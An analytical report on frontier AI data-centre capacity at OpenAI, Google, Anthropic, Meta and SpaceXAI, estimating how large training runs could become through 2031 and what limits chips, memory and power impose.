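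Most of Stargate is therefore due a year after the 2027 date in OpenAI's forecast. To have 10 GW or more in 2027, the company would need to rent a great deal of capacity elsewhere. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, by its finance chief (Friar, 2026), lists Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave among its suppliers. In November, OpenAI signed up for another 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

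OpenAI's biggest contract is for a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, where the company says it has secured about 8 GW of IT power (OpenAI, 2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the lease runs for 20 years. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028 and construction should continue until 2032, so only a small part of the site could be used for training runs before 2029. According to the trade site DataCenterNews, each generation of hardware there could consist of about 1.5 million NVIDIA chips. At NVIDIA's planning figure of 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 MW, those chips would need 3.75 GW, less than half of the site's 8 GW. The chip count therefore probably covers only part of the site, or assumes later chips that draw more power. OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia is at an earlier stage. The company plans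 to contract 3.2 GW of electricity for it, to be delivered between 2028 and 2032.

### Google

Google owns more AI chips than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and that perhaps 4 million of Google's were installed. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's Gemini models. The other half goes to DeepMind and to other uses such as recommendation systems.

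Google's chips are spread across many medium-sized sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed 15 sites under DeepMind's name that would be running by the autumn. Together they would hold about 2.2 million H100-equivalents if that summer's additions arrived on time. The largest, at Pryor in Oklahoma, had about 310,000, less than a third of Abilene's capacity. On these figures, a Google run that needed more than Pryor's capacity would have to link several sites.

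Epoch AI expected the site under construction at Goodnight, Texas, to grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 to 2 million in October 2027, and the one at Fort Wayne, Indiana, to reach 1.4 million by April 2028. Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's largest site is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic is the only user. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts of IT power. It has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips deliver less computing per watt. Eighteen buildings are running. Epoch AI expects another 14, with the newer Trainium3, to bring the site to 1.75 million H100-equivalents by March 2028.

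The site is part of Rainier, a larger Amazon project. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that in October 2025 Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across several states, about half of them in Indiana.

In June, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the only user of two other Amazon sites, Madison and Ridgeland, and of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre in Memphis. If Madison has grown on schedule, these three sites and New Carlisle now have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with Anthropic's total of 1.19 million at the end of 2025. The 1.8 million excludes the chips that Anthropic rents from Google and its shares of Colossus 2 and a site in New York State.

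Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 because demand for Claude exceeded its supply of chips. The deal, agreed in the spring, also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

Anthropic has also signed far larger contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted deals made since October 2025. They total 14.8 GW, on top of 1 to 2 GW that Anthropic had reserved earlier, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of that reporting. In August, Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, described one of the past year's deals, a six-year, $45 billion agreement with the cloud company Nscale for 460 MW. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) covers another.

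The capacity will arrive over several years, and the contracts don't show how much Anthropic will have at any given date. In its April memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and predicted that it would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027. OpenAI had a reason to guess low, because it was arguing to investors that it was well ahead of Anthropic, and it wrote the memo before Anthropic's summer deals. The outside analysts who forecast 5 to 6 GW for OpenAI at the end of 2026 forecast the same for Anthropic.

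### Meta

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but probably less than half of them served Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's largest operating site is Prometheus in Ohio, with 770,000 H100-equivalents and 676 megawatts of IT power in Epoch AI's latest ranking. Meta owns the chips there and is the only user. It also rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave under contracts that began in late 2025.

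Meta's next flagship, Hyperion in Louisiana, is not running yet. Satellite images from September show three of the nine buildings complete and their cooling almost finished. Epoch AI's November dashboard projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the site by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated later that month, projects 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million at the end of 2029. The new dates are based on when the local utility expects to open the gas-fired power stations that will supply the site, in 2028 and 2029.

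Hyperion could grow further. Mark Zuckerberg promised in 2025 that it would "be able to scale up to 5 gigawatts over several years" (ETCentric, *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts*), and Fortune (2026) found that Meta had since laid the financial groundwork for a much larger site than it first planned. Epoch AI projects 2.1 GW of IT power in 2029, or about 3 GW of facility power even with a generous allowance for cooling.

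### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI had the least capacity of the five at the end of 2025 but has since built the world's largest known AI data centre. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has about 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power. The largest known data centre in September 2024, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100-equivalents.

SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* does not report how they divide the chips. The size of the largest data centre is therefore a poor guide to the size of the largest training run, because SpaceXAI can't use chips it has rented out unless it gets them back.

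Epoch AI projected in August that a third building would bring SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to 1.82 million H100-equivalents and 1.5 GW by late February 2027. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company aimed to add 660,000 chips and have about 1.44 million running by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's projection implies an increase from August of about 280,000 chips of the kind already at Colossus 2, less than half of the company's planned addition.

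Musk told employees in August that SpaceXAI was aiming for 10 GW by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* put its existing sites at a rated 1.4 GW. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 MW in about 16 months, which was very fast. To meet Musk's target, the company would have to add roughly nine times that capacity in the same length of time. It may well keep building faster than its rivals, but it is very unlikely to reach 10 GW by then.

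### How firm are the plans?

The table sorts the main plans by how far along they are. "Under construction" includes extensions of sites already running. "Contracted" means a company has signed for capacity or power, whether or not construction has started. The last column gives companies' own targets.

| Developer | Operating | Under construction | Contracted | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene; share of Fairwater Atlanta | Six more US Stargate sites, about 8 GW, mostly for late 2028; UAE site | Ohio, about 8 GW, 2028–2032; 457 MW of AMD chips | "Low double-digit" GW in 2027; 30 GW by 2030 |
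| Google | About 15 medium-sized sites | Goodnight, 2 million H100-equivalents by late 2027; Fort Wayne, 1.4 million by April 2028 | Rented capacity from SpaceX | |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle; Colossus 1; share of Colossus 2 | New Carlisle extension, to 1.9 GW by March 2028 | 14.8 GW signed in 11 months, over several years | |
| Meta | Prometheus | Hyperion, 1.1 GW by end of 2028 and 2.1 GW by end of 2029 | Rented capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Up to 5 GW at Hyperion |
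| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, partly rented out | Colossus 2 extension, to 1.5 GW by early 2027 | | 10 GW by end of 2027 |

The columns overlap, so adding them up would count some capacity twice. A site can be under construction and also be part of a company-wide target. Chip deals can cause the same double counting. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced agreements with NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom for chips that would draw 26 GW in total, as The Information reported. Those chips have to go into data centres, including ones that OpenAI has announced separately. The Ohio site will use NVIDIA chips, so some of its 8 GW may also be in the 26 GW.

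Some of these companies supply one another. Anthropic's computing capacity includes SpaceXAI's chips at Colossus 1, and Google both supplies Anthropic and buys from SpaceX.

### Total capacity or a training run?

The largest capacity figures from executives are for whole companies or sites, not single training runs. Musk's 10 GW is for all of SpaceXAI's data centres, and he justified it by the $300 billion to $500 billion a year they could earn at $30 to $50 a watt. Revenue on that scale would come from selling computing or AI services, which would leave fewer chips for training. OpenAI's 30 GW is also a company-wide figure, while Zuckerberg's 5 GW is for one site.

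Some of this capacity isn't designed for training. Friar describes Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, as an inference chip, and treats training, high-volume inference and always-on agents as workloads with different needs. Epoch AI warns that even a site with chips suited to training may run many jobs at once or serve several users.

The clearest figure for a future run comes from outside analysts at Epoch AI. In late 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolated from past growth that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 1.7 times all of Colossus 2 today. No company has adopted this figure as a plan. Kaplan's remark about 10²⁶ FLOP does concern single runs, but he was describing how little compute a developer might need, not how much Anthropic plans to use.

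### How earlier announcements turned out

Announcements have been most reliable for sites where construction was well advanced. Epoch AI expected Abilene to be complete in the third quarter of 2026, and the site seems to have been about a month late. SpaceXAI was aiming for around 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 and has passed that figure. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic to spend USD50b building custom AI data centres in US*, Anthropic said in 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centres with the infrastructure company Fluidstack and open the first sites, in Texas and New York, during 2026. Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site in New York had about 110,000 H100-equivalents by the end of May.

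Prometheus opened on time but has grown more slowly than expected. In January 2026, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported Epoch AI's projection that Prometheus would exceed 1,360 megawatts by late that year. Prometheus now has 676 megawatts of IT power. The January figure may have included cooling, but the comparable current figure would still be at most about 1,010 megawatts, because facility power is at most about 50% higher than IT power. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with no publicly identified user, also seems to be behind. Epoch AI had expected it to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents in mid-November, which would have made it the third-largest in the world, but it is not in the top five.

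News reports also call sites "operational" when only part of the planned capacity is running. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) described New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025. Epoch AI counts seven working buildings at that time, with 398 megawatts of IT power, while the plan was for 30 buildings and 2.2 GW. In September 2025, Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reported that Abilene was operational and could deliver 5.5 GW. One building was running, with 103 megawatts. The 5.5 GW figure probably covered several planned sites.

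Plans further from completion have changed more. OpenAI said its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but by April 2026 Epoch AI did not expect Milam to be finished until the end of 2028. At Abilene, OpenAI planned to expand from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power. It then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring 0.9 GW site. In June, Epoch AI expected the expansion to have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, all for Microsoft's use, by November 2027, which is more than the original eight buildings.

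## How large a run could these sites carry, and when?

Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If one developer used the whole site for a single 90-day run, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the run would come to:

1.5 million × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents during 2029. On the same assumptions, a site of that size could carry a run of 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The table shows each run as a multiple of the three baselines, with Abilene for comparison.

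| Site | H100-equivalents | 90-day run, 16-bit | Multiple of 10²⁶ (most Claude models of 2026) | Multiple of 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | Multiple of 1.3 × 10²⁷ (highest estimate for 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, nearly complete | 1.0 million | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 31 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Colossus 2, running | 1.5 million | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 46 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Hyperion, during 2029 | 3.7 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 114 | 23 | 9 |

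A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 10 times the lowest baseline, needs about 325,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. At least five sites already have more than twice that. A run 10 times the size of Grok 4's needs 1.6 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. A run 100 times the size of Grok 4's needs 16 million, about three times the capacity of the largest site under construction.

Training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic would double the size of every run in the table, and the gain is larger on NVIDIA's Rubin chips. The Stargate site in New Mexico should have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. If all of that capacity came from Rubin chips, a 90-day run there would use 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic but 7 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. A developer who stayed with 16-bit arithmetic would give up more than three quarters of the chips' speed, so the 8-bit figure is probably the better guide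 for sites that open from 2028.

### How much of a company's computing goes to one run?

Few companies would give a whole site to one training run for three months. According to Epoch AI's figures, final training runs probably used only about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, with inference and experiments using most of the rest.

A run lasts only a few months, so its share of a company's chips during that time can be much higher than its share of the year's computing. If the company's stock of chips stays constant, a twentieth of a year's computing equals every chip for 18 days, or a fifth of the chips for 90 days. If the stock triples evenly during the year, the year's total computing is 1.8 times what it would be with a constant stock, and a twentieth of it would occupy 37% of the chips the company had in January for 90 days. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so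 using 20% to 37% of that stock for 90 days gives a run of between 1.1 and 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. This assumes OpenAI uses all its computing for final runs that year on one model. A company that releases several large models in a year has less computing for each.

This calculation gives final runs a tenth of research compute, and the share is also small at companies with very different research budgets. Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million on research compute in the periods that Denain and Wu studied, while OpenAI spent $5 billion. MiniMax gave final runs the largest share of the three, but much of that came from Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 23% to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending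 on Hailuo.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend more of their research compute on final runs, since they can copy what the leaders learned from experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

AI tools that speed up research may push the share of final runs down further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of progress in AI software, borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

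**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Suppose AI tools let a company do four times as much research work. With the same compute, progress speeds up about 2.1-fold, because researchers have to wait for chips to test the extra ideas. If compute also quadruples, progress speeds up fourfold. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy chips for experiments. These figures come from an equation with assumed exponents, but Tadepalli argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on that equation.

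### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. So Anthropic seems to lean more towards research than OpenAI did in 2025.

In September Anthropic also published a breakdown of its research compute for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks these shares because they show where developers are concentrating their efforts. In *Measurements for understanding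 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these shares.

Neither percentage is the share that goes to a final training run. A single week would be a poor guide to that share anyway, because a company might be in the middle of a large run one week and between runs the next.

The spending figures are more useful. At $2 an hour for an H100 and the usual 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. At least half of the $8.9 billion went to research, so one such run would have used at most about 3% of Anthropic's research compute for the half-year. The company could have done several runs of that size without final runs taking up a large part of its research compute.

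Anthropic's spending has since risen. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If half of that goes to research and a tenth of the research share to final runs, Anthropic has about $2 billion a year for final runs. At the same prices, that would buy 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a single run 14 times the lowest baseline and about three times Grok 4's training compute. Newer chips should provide more compute per dollar, while splitting the budget between models would make each run smaller.

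This figure is close to Nesov's revised guess, in his reply to backslashN, of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's next large model. He reasoned from chips instead of money. The agreement makes both figures more believable, though both depend on guesses about how Anthropic divides its compute.

### A projection to 2031

Before that revision, Nesov had projected the largest pretraining runs for each year to 2031. He assumed that every run would last three months and use 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. He estimated how much power a leading company would have at the end of the year before each run, and how much of it would go to pretraining one model. His power figures cover only chips the company controls, not those that cloud providers use to sell access to its models. This partly explains why he expected 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 when other analysts expected 5 to 6 GW.

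For 2027 and 2028, Nesov assumed chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. For 2029 and 2030 he assumed Rubin, and for 2031 its planned successor, Feynman. He had to guess Feynman's speed. His company totals from 2028 onwards are based on a forecast of the world's AI computing by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The last two columns of the table each change one assumption. In the first, the run still uses Nesov's chips but trains in 16-bit arithmetic. In the second, it still uses 8-bit arithmetic but gets 10% of the company's power instead of roughly 30%.

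| Model year | Company's power | Power for one run | Nesov's projection | In 16-bit | With 10% of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁸ |

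In 2028, for example, 3 GW would power about 2.5 million Blackwell processors, counting the two in each GB200 package separately. Each does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so in 90 days at 40% utilisation they would do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 200 times the lowest baseline, 40 times Grok 4's training compute and 15 times the highest baseline.

The number format makes a twofold difference until 2028, when Rubin replaces Blackwell, and more than a fourfold difference after that. The 16-bit figure for 2031 assumes that Feynman has the same ratio of speeds between formats as Rubin. Changing both assumptions cuts the 2029 run from 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 6 × 10²⁷, which is about what Nesov projected for 2027.

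A 30% share is compatible with OpenAI's one-twentieth. If a company's power triples over the year, using 30% of its January power for three months takes only about 4% of the year's computing. Nesov's projection fits past practice so long as each company does one very large run a year and keeps expanding quickly. It would be too high for a company that trains several large models at once.

The dates are less certain. Nesov's figure for 2028 requires a company to have 10 GW by the end of 2027. Only OpenAI and SpaceXAI have announced targets that high, and both may well miss them. If 10 GW arrives a year late, the run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP will be a year late too.

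The projection may also be too high, since Nesov has cut his estimate for Anthropic's next large model to a quarter of what he had expected for 2027. One halving comes from assuming 16-bit arithmetic, and the other is equivalent to using half as many chips. The same fourfold cut would lower the 2028 figure to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10 times Grok 4. However, his figures cover only pretraining, so heavy reinforcement learning would add to the totals.

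### How long would 10 or 100 times take?

Growth rates offer a simpler way to estimate when such runs could happen. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that training compute grew about fivefold a year for the largest language models and fourfold for the largest models of all kinds. Runs could also grow more slowly, only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

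The table gives the time each rate needs, and the dates that follow if growth continues from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Growth a year | Time for 10 times | Time for 100 times | 10 times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁷) | 100 times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | December 2026 | May 2028 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | March 2027 | November 2028 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | January 2028 | July 2030 |

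At the fastest growth rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be happening about now. No run that large is known, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that its runs are much smaller. If Grok 4 still holds the record and growth resumes only now, every date is 17 months later. A run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would then come in October 2029 at the fastest rate and at the end of 2031 at the slowest.

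For now, the leading companies are expanding much faster than the chip supply. Josh You found that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, OpenAI's capacity should be growing roughly fourfold. It can grow faster than the world total because it started with a small share, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025.

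That can't last long, because if the five leading developers together grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise by a factor of 1.6 every year. They had between 38 and 50% at the end of 2025, so they would need every AI chip in the world sometime between mid-2027 and early 2028. Their growth has to slow towards that of the world total before then, unless chip production speeds up. One company could still keep its runs growing quickly for a while by giving each run a larger share of its chips, but going from a fifth of them to all of them would be a one-time increase of only a factor of five.

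The slow case is therefore more plausible for the late 2020s than for 2027. Production may still speed up. Epoch AI estimates that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second-quarter total, but one quarter is weak evidence of a change in the trend.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that figure in six years if it grew fourfold annually from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. On this path, the largest run would have used 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, close to the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. By December 2026 the path reaches 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the highest baseline. The largest known runs kept pace with this path for a year and a half but have probably fallen behind it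 since.

But the forecast was about what would be possible, and by that measure it is doing better. Colossus 2 alone could in principle carry a run of 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is above the forecast's path. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 33 million H100-equivalents for 90 days in 8-bit arithmetic. At NVIDIA's planning figures for Rubin, that would require a little over 9 GW. OpenAI's target of 30 GW by 2030 would be more than enough, and half of that would be enough if the company used most of its chips for one run.

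It is much less certain that anyone will do such a run by then. Nesov originally projected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, and his recent revision points to a later date. The current record is Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have to grow 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, which is close to the historical rate but well above the growth in chip supply.

### Spreading one run over many chips

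A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, and a single chip would take thousands of years to train it. Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once.

In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer. They exchange results many times in every pass through the model, so engineers keep them in the same server or rack, where connections are fastest. In pipeline parallelism, different groups of chips hold different layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Engineers can also put the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. These methods let a group of chips hold one complete copy of the model.

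Data parallelism then adds more copies of the model. Each copy works on different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The copies then average their results and all make the same update. The text they process between two updates is called a batch.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is a well-documented example. Meta used 16,384 H100s for much of the model's pretraining. Tensor parallelism joined the chips in groups of eight, and 16 such groups formed a pipeline, so each copy of the model took 128 chips. The 128 copies together processed about 16 million tokens per step. Utilisation was around 40%.

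Keeping the copies synchronized slows training, because they all have to wait for the slowest. One faulty chip can delay thousands of others.

More copies also mean a larger batch, unless each copy does less work per step. In Meta's arrangement, 1.5 million H100s would hold about 11,700 copies and process 1.5 billion tokens per step. A larger model would need more chips per copy, so there would be fewer copies, but the batch would still have to grow.

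Very large batches waste compute. Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. Once the estimate is good, extra text improves it very little. Sam McCandlish and other researchers then at OpenAI described the trade-off in 2018 with a quantity called the critical batch size. If B is the batch size and B_crit the critical size, then approximately:

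**steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)**

**data needed = minimum data × (1 + B / B_crit)**

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. Tripling the batch from there cuts the number of steps by a third but doubles the data and compute. A developer can therefore use more chips to finish sooner, but beyond some point most of the extra FLOP are wasted. Such a run would have a higher FLOP count without producing a better model. The critical size grows as the model improves during training, so larger runs can use larger batches. Nobody outside the companies knows how large it would get at 10²⁸ FLOP.

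### Training across several sites

Google has the most obvious reason to link sites. Its largest site, at Pryor, could carry a 90-day run of about 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. All 15 sites that Epoch AI lists for DeepMind could together carry nearly 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

Developers usually keep each copy of the model within one site and use data parallelism between sites, because the copies need to communicate only once per step. Training NVIDIA's hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, in batches of 100 million, would take a million steps, or one every 7.8 seconds in a 90-day run. At each step, two sites would have to exchange a 16-bit number for every parameter, which is 20 trillion bytes in each direction. Spread over the whole step, this would require a bandwidth of about 21 terabits per second each way, or about 130 with batches of 16 million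 tokens, as in Meta's run.

A single pair of modern optical fibres can carry tens of terabits per second, and a cable contains many pairs. The bandwidth is therefore expensive but attainable for a company that can lay or lease its own fibre. Distance matters less, because a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, while a training step lasts several seconds.

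Leading companies have already trained this way. Google reported in 2023 that it trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres at once, keeping all copies of the model in step. OpenAI said in 2025 that it pretrained GPT-4.5 across several data centres because it wanted more computing than one high-speed network could provide. These runs are good evidence that the method works at the frontier, but they don't prove that it works equally well with millions of chips. Gemini Ultra used only about a ninetieth of the compute that Colossus 2 could provide in 90 days.

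Other methods need far less bandwidth because the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then average the changes each copy has made since the shared starting point and continue from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 21 terabits per second in the example would fall to an average of about 40 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial link can carry. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them may give a worse model than synchronizing them at every step.

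The published tests of DiLoCo are small by frontier standards. The first used models of up to 400 million parameters. Google's later experiments went up to 10 billion, and the loss in quality shrank as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger runs. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A leading company could be using similar methods at a much larger scale without having said so.

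Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Chips at different sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks without exchanging data at every step. The main site only has to collect the attempts and occasionally send out updated parameters. For a model with 10 trillion parameters stored in 8 bits, sending an update would take 80 seconds over a link of one terabit per second. A run therefore depends less on having one enormous site when more of its compute goes to reinforcement learning.

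## What could hold the growth back?

A run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would take far more chips, electricity and money than any run so far, and probably more time and data too. A shortage of memory for AI chips is already slowing the build-out. The other limits are less pressing today, and how soon each one becomes a problem depends on how fast companies try to grow.

### Chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive in volume. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, including 4 million in the last quarter. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, 120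 million by the end of 2027 and 300 million by the end of 2028.

Each chip combines parts that come from very few suppliers, and a shortage of any one part holds up the finished chip. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory hold the model's parameters and deliver them fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which carries far more connections than ordinary packaging can.

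Advanced chip packaging ran short first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

High-bandwidth memory became scarce as the packaging shortage eased. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and all three have effectively sold out. Newer chips also need more of it. NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

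The supply of advanced logic may be the next limit. In 2025 the four designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI, so they could still get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. If their use doubled every year and total production stayed the same, they would need all of it by about 2028. TSMC's expansion pushes that date back, but Rubin needs one of the newest manufacturing processes, where there is less capacity to take from others. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years and building a new one takes four to five, so most of the factories that will make the chips of 2028 must already exist or be under construction.

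But suppliers can respond to shortages, as TSMC did with packaging. Intel is now selling a rival packaging method, and Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship more than 130 million AI chips with advanced packaging over the next five years. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a single run in 2030 could have between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents, enough for at least 10²⁹ FLOP. Even the low end of that range would allow a run 200 times the size of Grok 4's. Chip supply therefore seems more likely to delay a very large run than to prevent it.

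### Power

The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, which is about 2.3-fold a year. Known plans fall short of that pace. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in early November, lists New Carlisle as the largest site, with about 1.04 GW of IT power. If the trend continues, the record should reach about 4 GW by mid-2028, but the largest planned site in the ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have only 2.26 GW by then. A site that nobody has started building could still set the record by then, since SpaceXAI built most of Colossus 2 in 16 months. Companies can also link several sites for one training run.

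Total demand for electricity is a bigger problem. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will buy about 180 million H100-equivalents in 2028 alone. At NVIDIA's planning figure for Rubin, those chips would need about 50 GW. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI have forecast that the entire US AI industry could need more than 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW at the time of the forecast (Modern Power Systems, *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*). Chip sales can hardly keep growing at the present rate through 2028 unless electricity supply grows much faster than that forecast implies.

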